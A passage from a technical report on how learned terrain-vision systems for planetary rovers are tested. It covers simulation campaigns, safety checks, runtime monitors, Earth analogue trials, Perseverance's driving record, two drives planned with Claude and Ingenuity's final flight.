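The loop can also make errors less serious. A network that misses a patch from eight metres may detect it from five, in time for the rover to turn. The image score can therefore overstate or understate the risk, and finding out which requires simulating the whole loop.

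### How VIVAS makes its test drives

ESA paid for VIVAS, a general method for testing a complete autonomous system in simulation with its learned components running inside it. Solenix's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023) describes the project, which Solenix, the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler and the company Trasys carried out between May 2022 and June 2023.

An expert first writes an abstract model of the mission by hand. The model lists the states the rover and its surroundings can be in, such as "on square (1,2), at noon, with a target nearby", and the steps that lead from one state to another. It contains no pictures and little physics. The tester also lists the conditions the tests must cover, for example three times of day and six target positions.

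VIVAS then uses a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach, to find a scenario for each combination. It gives the model checker a claim that should be false, such as "the rover never passes a target in the evening". The model checker returns a sequence of steps that violates the claim, and VIVAS uses that sequence as the test scenario.

Another program turns the abstract scenario into a concrete one by giving it numbers, such as exact coordinates, temperatures and the Sun's height. One abstract scenario can produce several concrete ones.

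The 3DROV simulator models the power, temperature and movement of the rover from ExoMars, ESA's Mars rover programme, and generates the pictures that the learned component interprets during each simulated drive. The planner acts on the component's output, so a mistake can change the rest of the drive.

Finally, a monitor checks the record of the run against the stated property. It also checks whether the run still matched the scenario, since a rover that takes an unexpected turn may never reach the situation the test was meant to cover.

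| | Run matched the scenario | Run departed from the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Property held | Pass | Warning: the situation remains untested |
| Property violated | Failure found | Warning: unexpected failure |

This second check is valuable because counting runs that departed from their scenarios as passes would inflate the results. The coverage figure still measures only how much of the expert's list was covered. If the abstract model has no state for a crust over loose sand, VIVAS can report full coverage without driving the rover onto one.

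### What the two rover cases found

In one case, a learned model predicts how long the rover must heat its motor electronics before it can move, and the planner uses the prediction to decide what fits into a day. ESA's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the estimates were adequate for collecting samples, but that the system seemed to overestimate the time and energy needed when the rover also had to drive, especially in good light. The team suspected that the system underestimated the power from the solar panels in full sun. Testing the heating model alone wouldn't have exposed that, because the panels are a different part of the rover.

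The other case is closer to terrain vision. The rover drove over a three-by-three grid of squares, each 3 metres wide, and looked for unusual objects worth studying. Its detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The team trained it on 1,200 simulated images of typical ground, cut into 79,200 patches. The network should rebuild an unfamiliar patch badly, so the software reported an object when the difference between a patch and its rebuilt version exceeded 0.25.

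The team combined two routes, three times of day, six target positions and three kinds of target into 108 runs. The rover found the target in 60 of them (56%), compared with a specification of 80% for the detector by itself. In runs without targets, it raised 5 false alarms in 132 images (4%), compared with a specified 16%.

If the detector had kept its 80%, the rover would have found about 86 of the 108 targets, so the shortfall is too large to be chance. ESA attributes it to uncertainties and inaccuracies that emerge in the complete system. Detections and false alarms were both lower than specified, as would be expected if the difference scores were generally lower on the drive than in the detector's own tests. In that case, a threshold below 0.25 would recover some of the missed targets but cause more false alarms. ESA recommends adjusting the threshold and retraining on images from the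 failed runs. It also warns against relying on the low false alarm rate, because nine squares cover very little terrain.

The team extended this case by letting the rover drive to an object, study it and return to its route, which worked for objects that weren't too far away. None of the runs tested whether a network could keep the rover out of sand. A team could reuse the method with a property such as "no wheel enters loose sand", but the simulated sand would need to look realistic enough for the network and trap wheels as real sand does.

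Simulated drives also show how much stricter a component's requirement must be than the rover's. In ESA's example, path-finding software must plan paths that stay 100 centimetres from obstacles so that the rover stays 50 centimetres away. The difference leaves room for errors elsewhere, such as in steering and position.

### A network that ranks paths and a check that decides

Another way to deal with a network's errors is to design the rover so that they matter less. In *MLNav*, Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022) tried this on ENav, the path planner in Perseverance's AutoNav software. The paper is several years old but is still a clear example of the design.

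At each planning step, ENav considers 1,694 paths. Each path is one of 14 turns on the spot followed by two 3-metre arcs, with 11 choices for each arc (14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694). ENav ranks the paths by estimated driving time and roughness. It then runs the slow safety check described earlier every 25 centimetres along the best-ranked paths, so a 6-metre path needs 24 checks. On rocky ground, many of the quickest paths fail, and the rover may have to stop while ENav checks more paths.

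MLNav adds a network that predicts, for every point of the height map and eight headings, how likely the rover is to fail the safety check. ENav includes this prediction in its ranking, so paths that will probably pass come first. The rover still drives only a path that has passed the safety check. If a wrong prediction puts a dangerous path first, the check rejects it and the rover loses some time.

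Daftry and colleagues made 12,000 height maps from 1,500 artificial terrains, and used 9,500 to train the network and 2,500 for validation. They then drove a simulated rover over a separate set of 1,500 terrains in ENav Sim, a simulator built for developing ENav. It runs an implementation of the flight software, makes artificial stereo images, calculates how the rover settles on the ground and includes wheel slip. The table gives the results for complex terrain, which means slopes of at least 15 degrees or rocks covering more than 7% of the ground.

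| Complex terrain | ENav | MLNav | MLNav with more varied paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives that reached the goal | 69.9% | 72.5% | 78.8% |
| Extra distance compared with a straight line | 25.4% | 20.4% | 17.6% |
| Safety checks per planning step | 377 | 283 | 317 |
| Planning steps with too many checks | 20% | 7.1% | 12.6% |

The first two columns are a fair comparison, and they show that the network mostly reduces computation. Daftry and colleagues consider the two success rates comparable. The 78.8% is harder to interpret because they didn't run ENav with the same varied paths, so some of the improvement may come from the paths rather than the network.

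They also replayed parts of two real Perseverance drives, using terrain rebuilt from the rover's own images. The average number of checks fell from 284 to 43 on one drive and from 271 to 28 on the other. ENav normally makes at least 275 checks, even after it has found a safe path. MLNav ran without that minimum, which probably explains much of the reduction. On easy artificial terrain, removing the minimum cut ENav's average from 275 to 74, and adding the network cut it further to 39.

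No simulated drive violated a safety limit. Every failure was a timeout or a failure to find a path. By the 3/n rule, 1,500 independent drives without a violation put the violation rate below about 0.2% for terrain like the simulator's. The design is a stronger argument for safety, because the network cannot approve a path.

### Hazards that the check cannot detect

The check covers hazards that can be calculated from a height map: rocks that would hit the rover's body, steps, holes and steep tilts. It doesn't protect against flat loose sand. MLNav's network wouldn't rank a sandy path lower either, because it uses the same height map as input and its training examples came from the same check.

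Replacing it with a network that recognises sand in photographs would help whenever the network is right, because the planner would rank sandy paths near the bottom of the list. But if the network classified a sand patch as bedrock, the path across it would move up the list and the check would let it through. The rover would be relying entirely on the network to avoid sand, even though the system diagram would still show a conventional check at the end.

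The check also depends on the height map. If stereo vision places a rock too low, the check may approve a path over it. A network trained on the check's results learns to prefer paths that the check approves, including any it approves by mistake. The assumption that the system is no worse than before is therefore worth testing in simulation.

Other designs let learned and geometric vision share the decision. Chiuchiarelli and colleagues, whose terrain costs appeared earlier, chose this because the two fail in different situations. Reflections, glare and deep shadow mislead the terrain network, while geometry can't distinguish variations below a certain scale. Their weighted sum gives each cell of the map the cost

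c = w_A × c_A + w_G × c_G

where c_A is the cost from appearance, c_G the cost from slope, and the two w's are weights.

When appearance and geometry costs are added together, a low value for one can offset a high value for the other. With equal weights of 0.5, no roughness term and an appearance cost of 0.2 for soil, flat soil has a total cost of 0.1 per cell. A slope steeper than 70 degrees has the maximum slope cost of 1, but if the network classifies it as soil, the total is only 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Crossing that cell adds 0.5 more than crossing flat soil, whereas a detour of six extra cells adds 0.6, so a planner that only minimises the sum would drive at the cliff.

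A hard limit on slope prevents this. *Deep Probabilistic Traversability with Test-time Adaptation for Uncertainty-aware Planetary Rover Navigation* (2024) combines both ideas. Its planner assigns a higher cost to ground where the predicted wheel slip is uncertain, and can treat ground where the rover would probably get stuck as an obstacle.

Giving both geometry and the network a veto is safer still, but it combines their false alarms. If geometry wrongly rejects 5% of safe ground and the network 10%, the rover can't use between 10% and 15% of the safe ground. The veto also doesn't protect the rover from sand that the network misses.

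### How large an error the rover can tolerate

When the network is the only protection, a team needs to know which of the network's errors are dangerous. A perception contract is a condition on the vision system's output that keeps the vehicle safe if it always holds. Hsieh and colleagues call this condition an abstraction and derive it by working backwards from the controller.

The method begins with the states the vehicle must never reach, such as being outside its lane. Program-analysis tools then identify the vision outputs that would make the controller steer towards those states. The contract is the largest set of outputs around the network's typical output that excludes all of these unsafe outputs. A software verification tool confirms that the vehicle stays safe with any output in the set. This proof doesn't involve the network's internal numbers, so it avoids the main difficulty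 with proofs about large networks.

The second half of the argument is statistical and needs ground truth, because it depends on how often the real network's outputs stay within the set. Hsieh and colleagues measured this in simulation for a car that keeps to its lane and a farm robot that follows rows of maize. More than 90% of the outputs were within the set in some conditions, but far fewer were in others.

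A rover example can reuse the braking distance worked out earlier, which consists of 1.3 metres for processing a picture, 1 metre between pictures and half a metre in reserve. Suppose the rover stops when the estimated distance to sand is 4 metres or less. Then

tolerable error = 4.0 − (1.3 + 1.0 + 0.5) = 1.2 metres

To see why, suppose the sand is just over 2.8 metres away and the vision system overestimates the distance by 1.2 metres. The estimate is just over 4 metres, so the rover continues. A metre later the sand is 1.8 metres away, and with the same error the estimate is 3 metres, which triggers a stop. The rover covers another 1.3 metres before the software reacts, and it halts half a metre from the sand.

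Under the contract, the system must never overestimate the distance to sand by more than 1.2 metres when the sand is within 2.8 metres. Missing a sand patch from 7 metres away doesn't break the contract, and neither does placing the sand too close, though that causes unnecessary stops. Classifying a whole patch within 2.8 metres as bedrock does break it, because the system then reports no sand.

This is a much better target for testing than mIoU. Suppose a team drives toward 400 patches, in a simulator or a test yard, and the system keeps the contract at 392 of them, or 98%. The rover is expected to meet 50 dangerous patches during its mission, so if every broken contract put a wheel in the sand, its chance of getting past all 50 would be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

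The team could also use the eight failures to decide what to change. If most of them happened under a low Sun, the team could exclude a low Sun from the operating conditions. It could instead make the rover stop at an estimated 5 metres, which raises the tolerable error to 2.2 metres but puts more ground off limits.

### Alarms while the rover drives

A rover on Mars can't check the contract because it doesn't know the true distance. But it can monitor for signs that its vision is unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides such monitors by what they check: whether the vehicle is within its operating conditions, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the network is behaving abnormally. Its experiment was on software that detects runways for landing aircraft.

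Operating conditions are the easiest thing for a rover to check, since its clock and position give the height of the Sun. Light is worth checking because it can cause errors. *OWLS* (2026) describes a trial of a general-purpose vision model on real images from Perseverance and India's lunar rover Pragyan. The model could separate ground from hazards but misclassified some areas under extreme lighting, and the researchers suggest adding a small program that estimates visibility. They judged the results by eye because there were too few labelled images to calculate a score.

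Uncertainty estimates, such as the dropout variance used in ORBIT, can reveal abnormal behaviour. *Lightweight Uncertainty Quantification with Simplex Semantic Segmentation for Terrain Traversability* (2024) estimates uncertainty for each part of an off-road image, so that a robot can drive normally where the network is certain and switch to a safe mode elsewhere. Estimated uncertainty was highest, as it should be, for the kinds of object that differed most from the training images.

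But a network can be confident and wrong. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) reports a test on a mobile robot in which 51% of the predictions were classed as unfamiliar but confident, and none as uncertain. The researchers conclude that uncertainty should only support another signal.

That other signal is often a measure of unfamiliarity, such as surprise adequacy or an autoencoder's reconstruction error. However, an autoencoder can become so good at reconstructing images that it reconstructs unfamiliar objects well too, which keeps the error low (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026, *VAD4Space*). The VIVAS detector was an autoencoder, though with only 2,938 parameters it may be too small to have this problem.

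Unfamiliar ground may also be safe. *Do You Know the Way?* (2025) warns that robots with such detectors can be overly cautious and reject ground they could cross. The Curiosity images that Genilotti and colleagues used show that novelty can be very different from danger. Two experts had marked what was geologically new in the images, and their categories leave out loose sand but include meteorites, drill holes and bedrock, which is among the safer surfaces for a rover.

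### How many hazards an alarm catches

In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) tested an alarm that predicts danger directly instead of detecting novelty. They collected recordings of a wheeled robot driving off-road on Earth, in which a person took over whenever it was heading for trouble. Three people watched each recording and marked the moment when continuing became unsafe. Kang and Seo then trained a network to use the picture, the planned path and the speed to predict that moment up to four seconds ahead.

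Single pictures give unreliable predictions, so the alarm adds up the evidence over time:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − 3)

Here z_t is how far the current risk score lies above its normal level at that site, in units of its usual spread, and the alarm sounds when C reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 6. One odd picture with a z of 8 raises C to 5, and two normal pictures bring it back to zero. Four pictures in a row with a z of 4.5 add 1.5 each and trigger the alarm, although each has a lower risk score than the odd picture.

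The test covered 142 hazards at five sites that were absent from the training data. Kang and Seo set every method's threshold to allow about ten false alarms per hour of normal driving. Their alarm caught 85 hazards and missed 57. The best of nine earlier methods, which they had adapted to the task, caught 26.

One of the nine calculates how far the ground differs from normal ground. It caught 24 hazards, but 20 of them were at a site where bushes and tree trunks blocked the way. At the other four sites, where the danger often came from slopes and banks that looked passable, it caught 4 of 92.

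Allowing more false alarms wouldn't eliminate the missed hazards. At the three sites where a person steered the robot, detection levelled off at about 60% however low the threshold was set. Kang and Seo suspect that the missed hazards were rare in the training data, and they note that a low camera can't show a ditch behind a crest.

An alarm that misses 40% of hazards can still help. If a terrain network failed on one sand patch in 100 and the alarm caught 60% of those failures, undetected failures would remain on four in 1,000 patches, four times the limit set earlier. The benefit could be smaller, because the alarm may well miss the same sand that the network gets wrong. Training such an alarm for Mars would also be difficult, because a rover has no driver on board to take over.

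### What a false alarm costs

Unlike an aircraft, a rover can fall back on stopping and waiting for instructions. People on Earth then look at its pictures and send a new plan, usually for the next day. Curiosity's scientists typically have less than 12 hours to review new data and plan what to do next, according to Genilotti and colleagues.

Each false alarm could therefore end the day's drive. At its top speed, Perseverance takes about 1.3 hours to drive 200 metres. Ten false alarms an hour would mean one every 15 metres, and the rover would almost never finish a drive. To have a 90% chance of finishing, it could have only about one false alarm in 12.6 hours of driving, a rate 125 times lower than in the test by Kang and Seo.

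Counting false alarms per picture gives a less hopeless result. Their robot processed two pictures a second, so ten false alarms an hour is one in 720 pictures. A rover that takes one stereo pair per metre would process 200 pairs on the same 200-metre drive. If the rate per picture carried over, about a quarter of the drives would end early, and the average distance would drop to about 175 metres. Nobody has tested which conversion is more accurate, and evidence may not build up in the same way over pictures taken a metre apart as over pictures taken half a second apart.

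On Mars, false alarms could at least mark driving images worth keeping before the rover overwrites them. Experts could then label those images for later tests.

The rover could try something quicker before asking operators on Earth, such as taking another picture from a slightly different position or backing up along its own tracks. If a second look ruled out nine in ten false alarms, fewer than 3% of the 200-metre drives would end early. The second look must not also rule out real alarms, and it is most likely to do so when the ground looks equally firm from both positions.

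## Trials on Earth terrain and the record of driving on Mars

A simulator's soil model determines how far a simulated wheel sinks, so a team has to drive on real ground to learn how it affects a wheel. The team can do this at an analogue site, a place on Earth that resembles the surface of another world. Some are deserts, and others are indoor yards filled with sand and rocks.

### What a team can and cannot measure on Earth

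Images from an analogue site contain real camera blur, noise and glare, so nobody has to model those effects. More importantly, the team can examine the ground in the images by pushing a rod through a crust, measuring a rock with a laser, or deliberately driving into a sand patch and pulling the rover out afterwards. The resulting labels record how the ground behaves, unlike the labels people assign to Mars images.

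On Earth, the team can also drive over ground that the network rejected to check whether the rejection was a false alarm. Wheel slip measured on Mars can't show this.

Gravity is the hardest Martian condition to reproduce on Earth. It is 38% as strong on Mars, so a wheel carrying 100 kilograms presses down with about 370 newtons there, compared with 981 on Earth. Engineers can compensate by building a lighter test rover, such as JPL's Scarecrow, a stripped-down version of Curiosity without its computer. But the sand still has its Earth weight, which affects how firmly the grains hold together. Wheel slip measured in a desert therefore isn't a direct measurement of slip on Mars, even with the right load on the wheels.

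Sunlight on Mars is also less than half as strong as on Earth, and dust in the air scatters some of it into the shadows. The Moon has no air, so its shadows are much darker. Indoor test areas such as ESA's Mars Yard have to use a lamp instead of the Sun. The Mars Yard's lamp is 15 degrees above the horizontal as measured from the centre of the yard, but the angle is larger from the nearest rocks and smaller from the farthest. The shadows therefore vary across the yard in a way that they wouldn't on Mars, where the Sun is at the same height over a whole scene.

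A team testing a rover on Earth can put dust on the camera lens and lay a crust over loose sand. But it has to guess how thick and strong the crust should be, so the test covers only the crusts the team thought to make.

### Finding rocks in ESA's Mars Yard

Spee tested a learned rock detector in this yard on MaRTA, a 32-kilogram, six-wheeled rover that ESA built as a smaller version of its ExoMars rover. The network marks each pixel as hazardous rock or background. Other software then uses stereo vision to place the rocks on a map of the 5 metres ahead.

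MaRTA had no autonomous navigation software yet, so a person drove it with a gamepad. The trial therefore tested whether the system detected rocks, but not whether the rover would have avoided them. It used 82 still pictures, half taken under the lamp and half under even laboratory lighting, with the same scenes in both. An expert decided which rocks were taller than 12 centimetres and so counted as obstacles. A laser rangefinder measured the distance from the camera to each rock.

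| Rock height | Correct response | Detected under the lamp | Detected in even light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 cm | Detect | 94% | 82% |
| 10 to 12 cm | Ignore | 40% | 74% |
| Under 10 cm | Ignore | 8% | 30% |

The yard, rocks and camera were the same in both conditions, so changing the light was enough to more than double the rate of missed large rocks. Spee had trained the network on pictures taken under the lamp and suspects that it relies on shadows to recognise large rocks. A dusty sky on Mars also softens shadows, so this weakness could matter there.

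The 94% detection rate for large rocks is imprecise because the sample was small. The pictures contained about four rocks each, and half the rocks were large, so there were roughly 80 views of a large rock in each kind of light. Even if every view is independent, about five misses in 80 are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 12%.

The distance estimates were less reliable than the detections. Under the lamp, the average error was 32% for rocks within 2 metres and 41% for those between 2 and 3.5 metres away. Stereo matching often failed in the shadows, so there were few estimates to average. In the earlier braking example, the rover could tolerate an overestimate of 1.2 metres when the hazard was 2.8 metres away. The average error of 41% would be 1.15 metres at that distance, almost the whole allowance if it were an overestimate. Spee doesn't report overestimates and underestimates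 separately.

**Transfer to Mars.** Before the trial, Spee compared two ways of training the network. The version trained only on yard pictures had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.815 on new yard pictures but only 0.063 on real Mars images from MarsData-V2. The version trained first on Mars images and then on yard pictures scored 0.795 on the yard pictures and 0.212 on the Mars images. Spee used the first version because it did better on yard pictures.

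Some of the drop to 0.063 may come from the labels, because the yard labels were meant to mark only rocks taller than 15 centimetres and the Mars labels may include smaller ones. Even so, a team could not use the yard result to argue that this network would find rocks on Mars. The trial is better evidence about the parts of the system that don't depend on what Martian rocks look like. For example, the network took 4.49 milliseconds per picture on MaRTA's computer, so processing time was not an obstacle.

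The yard labels also show that access to the terrain doesn't guarantee good ground truth. Someone could have measured each rock with a ruler, but Spee was labelling alone and short of time. Two other neural networks proposed the outlines instead, and Spee picked the best of four versions for each picture. This worked for 78% of the pictures, and Spee selected the outlines by hand in the rest.

**From missed rocks to collisions.** Spee also estimates how often the rover would hit a rock. The network misses a large rock in 6% of pictures, and MaRTA takes about 20 pictures while approaching one. A miss carried over into the next picture about 75% of the time, so Spee counts the 20 pictures as five independent ones:

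0.06^(20 × 0.25) = 0.06⁵ ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻⁷

With 720 rocks per hour of driving, this means one collision in about five months if the rover drives 12 hours a day.

The same 75% can give a very different answer. Suppose the network misses the rock in the first picture with probability 0.06, and each miss then has a 75% chance of repeating in the next picture. The probability of missing the rock in all 20 is

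0.06 × 0.75¹⁹ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

This is more than 300 times higher, or about one collision every five and a half hours of driving. Spee warns that the estimate is extremely sensitive to how strongly the pictures depend on each other. A safety case would need to measure that dependence over whole approaches to a rock, which 82 still pictures can't capture.

### Nine kilometres in the Moroccan desert

A desert has natural sunlight and enough room for long routes. MADMAX, one of the analogue datasets that Spee lists, comes from a German Aerospace Center (DLR) field campaign in Morocco. The team recorded 36 runs at eight Mars-like sites with a portable set of cameras and motion sensors. The runs covered 9.2 kilometres in total, and the longest was 1.5 kilometres.

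The task was to work out the route from the recordings. Satellite navigation with two antennas gave the true position and heading, with their uncertainties. DLR ran two existing navigation programs, ORB-SLAM2 and VINS-Mono, and published their accuracy as a baseline.

In a rover's safety case, a trial like this could support the allowance for position error, which was half a metre in the braking example. It can't show whether a network recognises sand, because the satellite receiver records only where the cameras were.

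A team could add that information by testing the ground along the route. Meeting the requirement worked out earlier would take about 3,000 independent sand patches. At five minutes each, probing them would take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one person. Nobody can do this on Mars. The results would apply only to Moroccan sand, but they would at least show how often a network misjudges the strength of sand from its appearance.

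### What Perseverance's distance record covers

Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026 (Verma, *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, 2026), and no vehicle has driven farther on another world (NASA, 2026). The previous record was 45.16 kilometres, which Opportunity covered in a 15-year mission (NASA JPL, *Perseverance Navcam Image Marks Record Drive*). Perseverance's longest drive in one Martian day was 411.7 metres, on 19 June 2025, and took about 4 hours and 24 minutes (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record*, 2025).

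AutoNav did most of this driving. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* reports that AutoNav drove about 90% of the distance, compared with about 5% for the earlier version on Spirit and Opportunity. In The Straits Times' *NASA’s Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*, project manager Steven Lee instead says that 90% of the drives are autonomous, with no human intervention. He is referring to the drive itself; people still choose the waypoints and mark possible sand traps beforehand.

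AutoNav uses geometry to detect rocks and slopes, and people look for sand, so these 45 kilometres are not evidence that a neural network can tell sand from bedrock.

Even for AutoNav, the distance driven supports only a limited safety claim. AutoNav drives account for about 90% of the rover's 45.22 kilometres, or 41 kilometres, and the rover has not become permanently stuck. By applying the 3/n rule to distance, the team could claim with 95% confidence that AutoNav drives lead to fewer than one permanent entrapment per 14 kilometres or so. For comparison, Spirit covered 7.7 kilometres in its whole mission, according to Punto Informatico's *Perseverance*. The claim also applies only to the kind of ground that planners chose, partly to avoid sand.

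The system has also changed during the mission. After the rover encountered dense boulder fields and steep slopes, the team ran thousands of simulations and then raised the tilt limit to 24 degrees. It also reduced the required clearance under the rover's body to 20 centimetres. Verma lists other changes, including tables that predict wheel slip and new braking software to avoid rocks. Kilometres driven under the old limits are therefore weaker evidence of how the rover drives now.

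Simulation suits decisions about tilt and clearance because these depend on the shape of the ground and the rover, which engineers can measure. They have no equally good model of how the appearance of Martian sand relates to its strength, so they couldn't rely on simulation in the same way to approve a terrain network.

### Learned vision that has flown

There seems to be no published case of a rover using a neural network to assess terrain while driving on another world. NASA's rovers and China's Zhurong use geometric hazard detection, and Spee describes the methods on China's Yutu rovers and India's Pragyan as similar. The evidence is weaker for the Chinese and Indian rovers because detailed descriptions of their software are scarce.

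The closest attempt was MoonNet, a network that the company Mission Control developed to segment images of the lunar surface. It flew on the first lunar mission of the Japanese company ispace, which also carried the Emirates' Rashid rover. MoonNet ran normally in lunar orbit, but the spacecraft then failed to land safely. In June 2025 Spee called MoonNet the only deep learning system ever deployed beyond Earth orbit. Its run in orbit shows that the software could operate after launch and the journey to the Moon, but does not show how well the network classifies terrain. MoonNet never influenced a moving rover.

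A small rover on China's Chang'e 6 mission may be a partial exception. In June 2024, on the far side of the Moon, it drove away from the lander and chose its own position and angle for photographing the lander. Chinese accounts credit artificial intelligence, but even if a neural network interpreted the images, composing a photograph is a different task from deciding whether the ground will support a wheel.

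A first trial might be possible on the processor in Perseverance's base station for Ingenuity, the small helicopter that landed with the rover. This processor is much faster than the rover's main computer, and the team now uses it at the end of a drive to work out the rover's position by comparing pictures from the ground with orbital images. Verma notes that the processor isn't hardened against radiation, which can flip bits in its memory, so the team wrote software to protect against these errors.

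A neural network on this processor would need similar protection, because a flipped bit can change one of its weights. MaRTA's trial couldn't test for such errors, since it ran indoors on a commercial Nvidia computer.

In the safest first trial, the network would classify driving images in the background, with no authority over the rover, while AutoNav and the planners worked as usual. Engineers would later compare its classifications with the wheel slip on the same ground. The rover would need to send to Earth only the network's classification of the ground under the wheel tracks and the slip measured there, not every image. High slip on ground classified as bedrock would reveal a possible dangerous error without adding any risk. The trial would not test the network on sand that planners had avoided, because there would be no slip measurements there.

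### Two drives planned by a vision-language model

In December 2025, JPL's engineers used a learned model running on Earth to plan two of the Perseverance rover's drives on Mars. The model was Anthropic's Claude, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input. The rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

The engineers first gave Claude data and guidance from years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed orbital images and slope data, and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then reviewed and revised its own waypoints. Claude also wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

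Next, the engineers ran the commands through JPL's digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover. JPL says they verified over 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

These variables describe a simulated rover and are not evidence about the real ground. A simulation can only predict hazards that its terrain model contains. If Claude had mistaken a sand patch for bedrock and the terrain model had also omitted the sand, the virtual rover would have crossed it without trouble and all the variables would have looked normal.

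Other parts of the process had to catch errors about the terrain:

| Possible error | What could catch it |
|---|---|
| A command that the flight software can't execute | The digital twin |
| A route that takes the rover to the wrong position | The digital twin |
| A rock or steep slope between waypoints | AutoNav, during the drive |
| Sand ripples mistaken for safe ground | The human drivers, from pictures taken on the ground |
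| Weak ground that looks firm in every picture | Wheel slip, once the rover is already on it |

The drivers adjusted the route where it passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly. Anthropic describes this as one of a few minor changes.

This detail seems to conflict with JPL's statement that the AI created the route without input from human route planners and used the same imagery they rely on. Both accounts can be true if JPL means only the first version of the route and the orbital images. Anthropic's account matters more for a safety argument because it shows that people were still checking for sand.

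The rover completed both drives. If they counted as two independent tests of the whole process, the upper bound on the process's failure rate would be 78% per drive. The drives are even weaker evidence of how well Claude read the terrain, because the drivers had corrected the route and AutoNav could steer around obstacles. Anthropic stated that the rest of the route held up well, but it was describing its own product.

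JPL could test the model's terrain assessment separately, without driving a rover. It has orbital images of ground that Perseverance has already crossed and records of the wheel slip there. Engineers could have the model mark risky ground in those images without access to the slip data, then compare its marks with the recorded slip. On future routes, they could also record every waypoint that drivers move and the reason for each change. Neither method would reliably find sand patches half a metre wide, which are too small for orbital images.

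The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. But if some of that saving came from drivers trusting the routes and spending less time on pictures taken from the ground, the process would lose the check that caught the ripples.

It is unclear whether the rover has driven any more routes of this kind in 2026. Verma wrote in October that the team is exploring generative AI to propose ways of steering AutoNav along long routes, but mentioned no further drive. Punto Informatico says that planners use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help choose waypoints, but gives no dates or results.

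### Ingenuity's last flight

The Ingenuity helicopter shows that a vision system with a long record of success can fail on new ground. NASA planned up to five flights, and Ingenuity made 72. The last one, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and photograph the area. Ingenuity climbed to about 12 metres, hovered and began to descend. Contact ended about 32 seconds after take-off, and later pictures showed broken rotor blades.

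Ingenuity's navigation software tracked visible features such as pebbles from one picture to the next, using a downward-pointing camera and no neural network to interpret the ground. The features' movement across the image helped it calculate the helicopter's speed over the ground. Engineers had designed the system for flat terrain with plenty of texture, but the last flight took place over steep sand ripples with few features.

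JPL, which built the helicopter, investigated the crash with AeroVironment, which had helped design it and supplied major parts. They presented their findings in December 2024. About 20 seconds into the flight, the software could no longer find enough features to track. The investigators think the resulting errors most likely left the helicopter moving sideways too fast when it touched down. In this scenario, it hit the slope of a ripple and tilted abruptly, and the force snapped the blades. The investigators had limited data and no witnesses, so they could not rule out other sequences of events.

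The seventy-one earlier flights were evidence only about the ground they crossed, most of which gave the software more to track than the last site did. Limiting the safety claim to flat ground with a minimum number of trackable features, rather than making it about "Martian terrain" in general, would have shown that the last site lay outside it. A rover's safety case needs equally specific operating limits for its terrain network, and someone has to check them again whenever the rover reaches a new kind of ground.

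According to Punto Informatico, for example, the glare of a low Sun forces Perseverance to stop in mid-afternoon when it is heading towards the Sun, and NASA wants to solve the problem so that the rover can drive for longer each day. Software that works despite the glare would need its own tests in that light, because the driving record so far includes few drives towards a low Sun.

Ingenuity's failure carries over less directly to terrain networks. A feature tracker can count the features it has found, so a low count is a natural warning sign. A terrain network has no equivalent count. It assigns a class to every pixel even when smooth sand provides almost no visual information, and its confidence may not drop.

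The consequences also differ. A helicopter that loses track of its motion still has to land within seconds, while a rover can stop, but only if it gets a warning that its vision has become unreliable. On smooth sand, that warning may have to come from gaps in the stereo map.
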